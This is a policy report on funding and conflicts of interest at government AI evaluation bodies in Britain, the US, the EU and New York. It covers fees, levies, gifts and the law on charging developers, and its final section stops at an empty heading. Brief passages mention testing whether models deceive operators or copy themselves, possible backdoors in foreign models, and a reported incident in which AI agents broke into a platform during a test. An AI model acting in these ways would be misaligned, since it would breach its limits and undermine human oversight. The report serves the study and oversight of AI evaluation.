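# Fees and conflicts of interest at public AI evaluation bodies

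## What are public AI evaluation bodies, and who pays for them now?

A public AI evaluation body is an organisation that a government runs or mandates to test AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with a similar body a year later. In Britain and the United States, developers, the companies that train the models, give these bodies access by voluntary agreement, and taxpayers pay for the testing. If the bodies charged developers instead, they would take money from the companies they examine.

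### From access to report

An evaluation begins with access, meaning whatever the developer lets the evaluator see and use. This may include an unreleased model, its safeguards (such as filters meant to block requests for help with cyber-attacks) or the company's internal records.

The testers then set the model tasks and attack its safeguards. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four things to look for. The first is help to malicious users, for example with cybercrime or acquiring weapons. The second is harm to society, such as manipulation and biased outputs. The third is the strength of the safeguards, which testers probe with methods ranging from automated attacks on the whole system to close study of a single component. The fourth is loss of control, which covers whether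 a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

Testers do not yet agree on a standard method, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps without a human prompt. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through can miss a huge mistake along the way, so somebody has to review every step the agent took. This review is slow, and testers have to judge how much of it to do.

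After testing, the evaluator reports its findings to the developer and officials, and sometimes to the public. For example, the AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, found that two recent open-weight models (which anyone can download) matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Evaluators can test downloadable models without permission, but they depend on the developer for access to a closed model before its release.

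The institute does not pass or fail models. Ministers wrote in 2023 that it would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. They also conceded that evaluators may underestimate what a system can do. If a test finds nothing alarming, the model may be harmless or the testers may not have pushed it hard enough, and an outsider reading the report will often struggle to tell which.

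### Regulators, private evaluators and in-house teams

Unlike regulators, the British and American evaluation bodies cannot give orders. In Britain, the fullest recent criticism of this is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of safety differ. The committee proposes leaving the institute as it is and creating a separate regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, while the institute would supply technical evidence to ministers.

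The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also argues for keeping the two roles apart, because regulatory powers would threaten the evaluator's standing as a trusted and independent technical body. The same reasoning applies to money. If an evaluator's usefulness rests on trust, anything that makes its findings look less disinterested makes it less useful, whether or not the findings change.

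Developers do most AI testing themselves. Their in-house teams can see more of a model than anyone else, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. The science ministry observed in 2023 that developers' tests followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. Little had changed by 2026, when the Commons committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

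Private evaluators do similar work from outside both the company and the government. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted them, though the Associated Press noted that developers can limit their access and do without their evaluations. For now, public bodies that have only voluntary agreements share this weakness, because a developer can turn them away too.

Public bodies differ from private evaluators mainly in their access to secret information, whom they answer to and who funds them. Some tests, such as those that bear on weapons, use information that governments do not share, and the science ministry argued that only governments can run them. The American centre will test models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A public body answers to ministers and legislators, while a private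 one answers to its clients or donors. Public bodies also get their money from the state. Ministers justified the British institute partly by the need for evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", and a fee from developers would put that independence in doubt.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British body (AISI from here on) began as a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023 and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the science secretary, Kyle (2025), told a Commons committee that it would become the AI Security Institute, a name he thought better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks.

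AISI is part of a government department. It spent its first years as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 a new government disbanded that department (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*) and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. It has no statutory powers of its own. The government once promised to put it on a statutory footing (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*), but in November 2026 the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British law.

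AISI is well funded by the standards of the field. Its official profile lists funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. A commentator in Mint put the government's 2025 award at £240 million, which would last between three and four years at £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for AISI, nearly twice its annual budget.

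AISI gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements with the major developers, not through this kind of funding. In October 2026, after a month of doubt over whether American companies would keep supplying models, the AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The legal position may change. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a clause that the government had tabled for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. The proposal already had critics.

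### The US centre at the Commerce Department

The American counterpart has had three names in three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and like AISI it has no regulatory powers.

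CAISI works through agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements cover related research and testing before and after public release.

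Congress capped CAISI's 2026 funding at $10 million, the figure press reports give as its annual budget. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 budget agreement, in which Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's work on AI and "up to $10,000,000" to CAISI. CAISI's maximum is about half of one per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion in funding, and the Associated Press estimated it at roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget.

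That budget pays for few people. Araujo and colleagues put the staff at around a dozen in 2024, and the Associated Press has since reported departures. By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Several groups have asked Congress to spend more on it. In April, the advocacy organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the House appropriators with 25 co-signatories, including universities, a software industry association and the software company Workday. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also urged policymakers to increase CAISI's funding.

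In June 2026, two members of the House proposed a section of law on the centre in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). The text was a discussion draft and did not change the law.

### The EU and other countries

The European Union's AI Office, launched in early 2024, combines regulation and evaluation, which Britain and America keep separate. It regulates AI across the EU market and has a safety unit and a programme of model evaluations. Araujo and colleagues recorded €46.5 million in setup funding. Fees raise a different question for an office like this, because companies cannot choose another regulator.

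Japan founded its institute in February 2024 under the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. It evaluates models and develops standards, and Araujo and colleagues group it with the British and American bodies as the "first wave". Singapore gave the job to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, which had started in 2022 with $37 million. Canada set aside C$50 million for an institute apparently modelled on the British one. These figures show governments paying for this work from public funds, but they date from 2024 and mix one-off with multi-year sums, so they cannot be used to rank the countries by spending.

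### Six terms for one imaginary test

The rest of the subject requires a few financial terms, which one invented example can illustrate. Suppose a public evaluation body spends £500,000 testing one new model.

If Parliament votes the £500,000 out of general taxation, the money is an appropriation, as are AISI's £66 million and CAISI's $10 million. If the body instead invoices the developer for the test, the £500,000 is a fee, which is a charge for a particular service to the party that receives it. A levy could raise the same sum without charging for a service. Ten developers might each owe the state £50,000 a year because the law requires every company of their type to pay, whether or not anyone tests their models that year.

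A gift is money or goods that a developer gives with no service owed in return. For example, the Treasury's October package included up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from AISI.

Cost recovery is a rule about how much to charge. Under full cost recovery, the developer in the example pays £500,000, the full cost of the test. If the fee were £600,000, the body would make a profit of £100,000. If it were £300,000, taxpayers would cover two-fifths of the cost.

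Suppose the developer has paid its fee and will have another model ready next year, which would bring the body another £500,000. One result is borderline, and a tester has to decide whether it deserves a warning. If a warning offends the developer, the body could lose next year's fee. This is a conflict of interest, meaning an interest that could improperly influence a judgement. The conflict exists even if the tester writes the same report she would have written anyway. Funding the body through appropriations does not remove the problem, since a government may also want its testers to reach particular findings.

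### Tests and advice

A developer might want to buy both evaluations and advice from a public evaluation body. An evaluation tests a model as it stands, such as whether it can help a novice attack a computer network and whether its safeguards prevent this. Officials need the results as much as the developer does. Advice is a recommendation about what to change, such as how to repair a filter, and its main user is the developer.

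AISI already provides both testing and advice. It says that it tests leading models and that its close collaborations with companies also allow it to support their safety-related decisions. CAISI develops best practices for industry alongside its testing. Testing and advice can be hard to separate in practice, because a developer can largely work out what to fix from a report that includes the exact prompt that defeated a safeguard. The distinction still matters for fees, because a body that tests a safeguard it advised on is evaluating a product it helped to make, and payment for the advice would give it a second reason to judge that product favorably.

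The British government has widened what AISI offers. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published in late 2026, the prime minister offered AISI's expertise to AI companies "to support them with independent evaluation of their AI models" and opened its capabilities to other countries. Some of these companies are among the best funded in the world, so they could be asked to pay for the service. That raises the question of whether a body that judges developers should be allowed to earn money from them, and if so, whether for tests, advice or both.

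## Which public bodies already take developers' money, and may the others charge?

There is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI charges developers for evaluating their models. The European Union, however, has made some AI companies liable for the cost of safety assessments, and from January 2027 New York will charge the largest developers to fund the office that supervises them. In Congress, two bills from the same sponsor would let the Commerce Department collect fees from developers, though for different purposes.

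To start charging, AISI and CAISI would need the power to charge fees and, separately, the power to keep them. A body that must hand its fees to the treasury has little to gain from pleasing the companies that pay them, so the rules on keeping income matter as much for independence as the rules on charging.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment, which shows that their products meet the Act's requirements, before selling them. Makers of most high-risk systems do this themselves, but some need an outside assessor. This is usually a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a national government has designated for the work. The company ordinarily chooses and pays the notified body.

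The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the Act, proposed that the Commission take over some of these outside assessments and charge the companies for them. The final law keeps the charge. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

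Under a new Article 75(1e), in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), a company applies to the Commission for an assessment, for which the Commission's AI Office is responsible. The Commission must then give the testing to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The company owes the fees for testing and assessment, and it pays the notified body's costs directly, so most of the money will probably not pass through the Commission's accounts. The article contains no price or formula for calculating one.

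The company still pays the notified body, but the Commission gives the body the job and can withdraw it immediately if the work is poor. The body therefore has more reason to worry about the Commission's opinion than about the company's.

Few companies will pay the charge. The AI Office handles two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model (one usable for many tasks, like those behind chatbots) by the same company or group that made the model. The second is systems that belong to very large online platforms and search engines. The law excludes from the first group AI in products that have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. That leaves mainly biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces or infers emotions, and their makers can sometimes assess themselves if they follow EU-wide standards.

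The timetable also delays payments from developers. The AI Office's exclusive powers over these systems began on 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence and enforcement*, 2026). But the duties on biometric and similar high-risk systems don't start until 2 December 2027, and companies have little reason to buy an assessment much earlier.

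The fee also applies only to systems, meaning finished products, not the models underneath them. Article 75(1e) therefore gives the AI Office no right to charge a developer for testing whether a general-purpose model helps people make biological weapons. Companies pay for something like product certification, while the public budget covers the work that most resembles AISI's. The amendments also require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure.

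A different provision, Article 75a, lets the AI Office reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, including staff and equipment, from a company that has broken the rules on the systems the office supervises. This could cover the outside experts and auditors whom the office may appoint. The provision reverses the usual worry about fees. Because the office recovers its costs only if it finds against the company, it might be too quick to find a breach when it is short of money. Companies have some protection because they can challenge its decisions at the Court of Justice.

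The amendments also mention fees for advice, but governments pay those. National authorities that call on the Act's scientific panel of independent experts may have to pay them at the same rate as the Commission does. The authorities may advise companies, especially small ones, on how to follow the Act, and the provision that allows this does not mention a charge.

### New York

New York will charge developers without selling them a service. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies that train the most advanced models. The largest of these companies must each pay a proportional share of the office's operating expenses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments creating this arrangement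 became law in March 2026 and take effect on 1 January 2027.

A company has to pay if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, makes its models available in New York, and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models owe nothing. Companies that have to pay must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a model in the state. The department can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file and can recover any unpaid assessment.

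This is a levy, so a company that dislikes the office's conclusions cannot reduce the office's funding by leaving New York. In a hypothetical case where the office cost $10 million and five companies paid equal shares, each would owe $2 million. If one of them stopped offering its models in New York, the other four would owe $2.5 million each and the office would lose nothing. With so few companies paying, though, they might still complain together, and legislators would hear them.

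The levy pays for supervision. Developers must report serious incidents to the office within 72 hours. The largest must also send it a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally, unless they agree on another schedule. The office can make rules, and from 2028 it will report each year to the governor and legislature. None of the duties Davis Wright Tremaine lists involves testing models. New York has shown that a government can make AI developers pay for oversight, but it has not yet had to decide whether they should also fund the body that evaluates their models.

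The levy may also be short-lived. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm thinks New York's could be a prime target. Both congressional bills described below would also override many state laws on AI development.

### What NIST can already charge for

CAISI can charge developers without a new law if its tests fall within the existing powers of NIST, its parent agency. Section 275a of Title 15 of the US Code requires the Commerce Secretary to charge for services that NIST performs for outsiders, unless waiving the charge would better serve the government's interests. Laboratories and manufacturers, for example, pay NIST to calibrate their instruments. The fee can be fixed or based on cost, and NIST can use it to reimburse the budget that funded the work.

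The power covers work for firms whose activities require standards or standard measuring instruments. An evaluation of a language model fits this description only loosely, because testers have few agreed standards to measure against. If it does fit, American law's default is that developers should pay, and free testing needs a justification. CAISI would have a good justification, since its agreements concern national security.

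Developers could also pay through a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner work on a project together. The laboratory may accept and keep the partner's money, staff and equipment. It may offer its own staff and equipment in return, but it may not pay the partner. In 2024 NIST used such agreements for a consortium of more than 200 organisations that it set up around its new AI institute.

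Legally, a developer that paid under an agreement like this would be contributing to joint research. But if the research consisted of testing that developer's model, the payment would be hard to distinguish from a fee. It would also be harder for outsiders to notice than a fee, because the parties could negotiate it privately without publishing a price. Finding out whether CAISI takes developers' money therefore requires checking its research agreements as well as its price lists.

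A federal agency needs specific permission of this kind to keep the money it earns, because the miscellaneous receipts statute requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury. The rule protects Congress's control over spending, since an agency that could add private money to its appropriation could do more than Congress agreed to fund.

If CAISI earned $10 million from developers, it would have twice the maximum funding that Congress set for 2026. Legislators could reasonably object, even if NIST had legal authority to charge every fee. It would be safer for CAISI to get explicit permission from Congress than to rely on a broad reading of a law about measurement services.

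### The fees in two federal bills

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would grant that permission. It would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, "with additional fee authority from IVOs and large frontier developers", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. An IVO, or independent verification organisation, is a private assessor that the government licenses to check AI developers.

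An authorisation only sets an upper limit, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year. But the figure is ten times CAISI's 2026 maximum, so the drafters evidently did not expect fees to replace public funding. The summary does not specify the size of the fees or which activities they would pay for.

Under this draft, CAISI would evaluate AI systems, write voluntary standards and license the IVOs that audit the largest developers. It could also charge both the developers and the IVOs fees. Of the laws and proposals described here, this one comes closest to letting a public evaluation body earn money from the companies whose models it tests. The licence fees create another risk, because a body that depends on them could become reluctant to reject applicants or revoke licences.

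Another part of the draft would create a programme for testing AI systems with help from the government's National Laboratories. The laboratories would have to be reimbursed for the resources they provide unless the Commerce Secretary waived the requirement. The summary does not specify whether the companies or another government agency would pay.

ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers expected the draft to fail in the House because parts of industry and several members of Congress opposed it, and suggested treating it as a starting point for discussion. The draft's audit requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

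Seven weeks later, Obernolte put his name to a narrower text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July. It contains no licence fee for IVOs. Its only fee falls on "large frontier developers", which must file an annual disclosure statement and together cover the cost of running the register. A developer that failed to file or pay would be barred from developing, deploying or operating its most advanced models, and would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

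The bill calls this charge a fee, but it works more like a levy because companies get no test or advice in return. It would also raise little money, since the bill only allows charging for the small cost of keeping a list of companies and their owners. The bill does not specify whether the Commerce Department could keep the proceeds, so under the ordinary rule they might go to the Treasury.

The FRONTIER Act's fee applies to a different set of developers than New York's. The act counts a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A young company that spends heavily but sells little could therefore owe the federal fee and nothing in New York. Spending may be the better test of who can pay, at least for companies that investors fund long before customers do.

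Under the bill, developers would make the larger payments to private assessors. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year, and the very largest would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. Neither the developer nor the annual auditor could hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations. The government would neither pay for these assessments nor earn anything from them.

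Even without a specific licence fee, the Commerce Department could perhaps charge IVOs under section 9701 of Title 31, a general law that lets federal agencies charge for a service or "thing of value", which can include a licence. But without further permission from Congress, the department would have to pass the money on. The two bills may therefore differ less in whether anyone could charge for a licence than in whether the licensing body could fund itself from the fees.

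### Britain

British law makes it easier to sell a voluntary service than to impose a compulsory charge. Government departments can generally make contracts as a private person can, so AISI could probably charge for an evaluation that a developer was free to refuse. The prime minister's offer of independent evaluations to AI companies looks like such a service, although it mentioned support and not a price.

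The government needs Parliament's authority to charge a developer that has no real choice. In the leading case, *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies*, the Food Controller, a government official, allowed a dairy company to buy milk in certain counties after the First World War only if it paid twopence a gallon. The company agreed but later refused to pay. The courts held that the charge was unlawful because Parliament had not authorised it, and that the company's agreement made no difference.

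The same reasoning would apply if the government made an AISI evaluation a condition of releasing a model, so it could not then rely on a developer's signature to justify the fee. Ministers would likewise need clear words in the Act to make companies pay for inspections under the clause they have tabled for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

A later case is closer to the sale of advice. The London borough of Richmond charged property companies £25 for an optional meeting with its planning officers before they applied for permission to build. In 1991 the House of Lords ruled against the council in *McCarthy & Stone v Richmond*, because the advice was part of its work as a planning authority and no law let it charge for that work. The ruling concerned a council, whose powers all come from statute, so it does not directly bind AISI while AISI has no statutory powers. It would become much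 more relevant if Parliament put AISI on a statutory footing, as the government once promised. An Act that gave AISI duties but no power to charge could make charging harder than it is now.

Fees would increase AISI's budget only if ministers arranged for it to keep them. A department may spend its income only within limits that the Treasury and Parliament have approved, and it surrenders the rest to the government's main account.

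Developers already give money to one of AISI's programmes, the Alignment Project. AISI launched it in July 2025 to fund outside researchers who study how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among its first backers. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million in early 2026, and Microsoft has also joined. AISI tests models from some of these companies.

These are gifts, and AISI passes the money on to others, so the project is less worrying than a fee for testing. AISI still has a reason to stay on good terms with its donors, since a company that resented a critical report could decline to contribute to the next round of grants. A gift is in one respect less secure than a fee, because the donor can stop at any time without losing a service it needs. The same concern applies, less directly, to the model credits for the new biosecurity laboratory.

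### Fees, levies, licence fees and gifts

| Type of payment | Who pays whom | What the money is for | Legal basis and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Makers of some high-risk AI systems pay a notified body working for the European Commission | Conformity assessment before sale | Article 75(1e) of the EU AI Act; in force, with the main duties starting in December 2027 |
| Fee | Outside customers pay NIST | Calibration and other measurement services | Section 275a of Title 15, US Code; in force, with no public evidence that CAISI uses it for model evaluations |
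| Fee | AI developers would pay AISI | Voluntary evaluations or advice | Probably possible by contract; no public evidence that AISI charges |
| Levy | Large developers pay New York's Department of Financial Services | The running costs of its AI oversight office | RAISE Act; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Levy, though the bill calls it a fee | Large developers would pay the US Commerce Department | The cost of a register of developers | FRONTIER Act; a bill |
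| Licence fee | Independent verification organisations would pay CAISI | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Great American AI Act; a discussion draft, which would also allow fees from large developers |
| Gift | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Microsoft support AISI's Alignment Project | Grants to outside researchers | Voluntary contributions; already under way |

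## Why charge developers, and what could be lost besides independence?

AISI and CAISI could probably find a legal way to charge developers, at least with help from their legislatures. Supporters can argue that those who create a risk should pay to have it checked, that fee income would grow with the work and depend less on yearly budgets, and that charging would save testers' time. These arguments rest on different premises, so one can be wrong even if the others are right. Charging could bias findings, and the public could also lose some of its access to models and some of its most useful research.

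### Those who profit from the risk

Suppose a company trains a model that can help people break into computer networks. The company collects the revenue, but the hospitals and banks that criminals might attack bear much of the risk. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, calls this "highly distributed risks despite concentrated rewards". If a company that creates a risk for profit owes the public evidence that the risk is under control, it should also pay for the testing, because otherwise taxpayers cover one of its business costs.

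*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, says that AI companies should arguably bear most of the cost of evaluating advanced models, because they stand to gain the most from them. The paper warns against also letting the companies do the evaluating. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), recommends funding public institutes and outside auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees.

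The argument supports charging developers as a group, but a levy would do that as well as making each one pay for its own test. A testing fee also wouldn't make developers pay for the full risk they create, because it is based on the work of testing. Economists' classic remedy for harm to outsiders is a tax equal to the harm. Two models that took equally long to test would incur the same fee even if one was far more dangerous.

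### The rising cost of a good test

An appropriation is a fixed sum, but an evaluation body's work grows with each new model and with the difficulty of testing it. A fee for each test would bring in more money as the work increased. This matters most if informative tests are getting more expensive, and AISI has published evidence that they are.

AI agents process text in small chunks called tokens. Testers limit how many an agent may use on a task, partly to save money. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular raised these limits. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each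 further gain cost twice as much as the one before.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July, estimated the longest task that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a higher limit, so tests with low limits underestimate them by a growing margin. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI warned that this could distort decisions about whether to release a model. On a set of healthcare tasks, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

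A fee that covered the cost of a test today would mostly pay for people, because single runs are still cheap. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. AISI's July analysis drew on 78 cyber tasks, and running each one ten times at $10 would cost $7,800. The American think tank IFP put the full cost of one technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, which would buy 35,000 runs at $10 each.

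Longer tasks could make evaluations much more expensive. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. If 50 million tokens cost $60, a task that uses a billion would cost $1,200 to run, and running 78 such tasks ten times each would cost almost $1 million. This assumes that token prices stay the same, but AISI expects them to fall.

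Some open-ended work is already expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and METR, a private non-profit evaluator, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the investigation used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI supplied free. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers, including AISI staff, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars in computing power to work on two unpublished research questions.

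The number of testers may have to grow too. Stein and colleagues scaled the audit staff of several American regulators to the size of the AI industry in 2024. The estimate based on aviation safety was 600 to 900 people, and the one based on medical devices was 100 to 200. They concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds of AI auditors, though they called their figures rough. IFP estimated in May 2026 that CAISI needed $26 million a year for a minimal service and $84 million for everything the government had asked of it.

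Fees would help to close this gap, but they would arrive late because a public evaluation body has to hire and train testers before it can charge for their work. Other sources of income would also grow with the industry. For example, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Evaluators can also cut their costs. The AI Security Institute is trying to predict expensive results from cheaper runs, and has released a free tool, optstop, for directing computing power to where it is most informative. A body that could pass every cost on to developers would have less reason to look for such savings.

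### Yearly budgets and scarce time

CAISI's funding shows why its supporters might want another source of income. IFP counted $15 million for 2026, made up of the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released models that IFP considers much better at large-scale cyberattacks. Thurnherr and colleagues also worry that falling public spending in some countries could leave institutes short of money, but they propose a wider range of evaluators with different funders.

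Fees would not take CAISI out of politics, because Congress could end the fees or the centre itself. The draft Great American AI Act, which would allow fees, would also end CAISI's authorities after three years, as Roll Call reported.

A fee-funded body would also depend on very few customers, which governments can influence. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. If AISI had depended on fees from those companies, it could have lost access and income in the same week. Public funding let it keep paying its staff while the governments sorted the matter out.

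IFP lists several other ways to fund CAISI, but charging developers for tests is not one of them. It suggests that other federal agencies could buy evaluations from the centre under existing law. This would bring in money without making CAISI dependent on the companies it tests, but IFP considers it only a stopgap.

CAISI's small staff had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Economists often argue that free services attract too much demand, and the same could be true of testing, because a developer that pays nothing has little reason to limit its requests. If it had to pay, it would request only tests worth the money to it.

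The weakest argument for fees is that they help decide which models to examine, since a test can be worth much more to the public than to the developer. A company might gladly pay for a report that reassures its banking customers but refuse to pay for one on biological weapons. Stein and colleagues would instead prioritize the models with the most severe and uncertain risks. Fees could still discourage minor requests, such as a repeat test after a small update.

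### Would developers walk away?

In *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that AI companies can "walk away at any time" from a voluntary system. He was criticising voluntary testing in general, but a fee would give companies another reason to leave.

Access can easily break down, as it did in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the company had earlier withheld the latest version of its Mythos model without explaining why. Neither case involved a fee, so they provide little evidence of how developers would react to one.

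Cost alone would probably not deter the largest developers. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, so a $500,000 test would have added less than 0.5%. Developers also gain from the tests. Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI's expertise complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The AI Security Institute points out that developers can use its feedback on particular attacks to improve their safeguards. OpenAI's $400,000 of free credits suggests that a company will sometimes pay for outside scrutiny, at least after a serious incident.

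But developers who pay a fee may expect a say in the timetable, the choice of tests and the wording of the report. They would also have to agree on a contract with the evaluation body, possibly just before a release, when time is short. CAISI often receives versions of models with safeguards reduced or removed, which the public cannot get. If a fee led developers to withhold these versions, the loss would far outweigh the income. Without an example of such a fee, nobody can yet estimate how likely that is.

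### Work that no developer would order

Some of the most useful work has no obvious buyer. IFP wants CAISI to supply "answers the market won't", such as whether foreign models contain backdoors and how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. Companies are also unlikely to pay for AISI's comparison of open and closed models or its research on whether ordinary tests underestimate what models can do. If testers' salaries depended on fees, this work would be the easiest to postpone.

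Even if developers paid for every evaluation of their own models, CAISI would need other funding for most of its work. IFP's budget for CAISI totals $84 million, with about $52 million for four programmes and the rest for support staff, computing and other overheads. Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations takes $13.7 million, roughly a quarter of the programme money. Developing tests and standards takes $24.6 million.

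Fees could pay for additional testers and leave the appropriation for research. A government could also limit the share of staff time spent on paid work. This should work over several years, but it would be harder in the short term because experienced testers are scarce. IFP thinks CAISI would need to pay senior researchers more than the normal top grade of the civil service to compete with industry. Until a body can hire more testers, every paid test takes staff away from other work. The government might also cut the appropriation once the fees come in, and the research would then lose the money meant to protect it.

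### Small developers and open models

A flat testing fee that is trivial for Google could be too high for a university or a new company. Sexton warns against oversight so burdensome that it deters responsible competition, and a flat fee would raise the same concern.

Lawmakers usually address this by exempting smaller companies. The Great American AI Act draft, for example, defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The later FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending so that the rules keep up with the companies that pose catastrophic risks, as explained in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Similar thresholds could apply to testing fees. A small company can still train a dangerous model, though, so companies exempt from the fee should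 still have their models tested.

Developers of open-weight models have little reason to pay a voluntary fee, since evaluators can download the models after release. A company that shared its closed model early would pay, while a company that published its model without warning would get free testing. Early testing is especially valuable for open-weight models because developers cannot recall them after release, so there is a good case for offering it free.

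### Private evaluators

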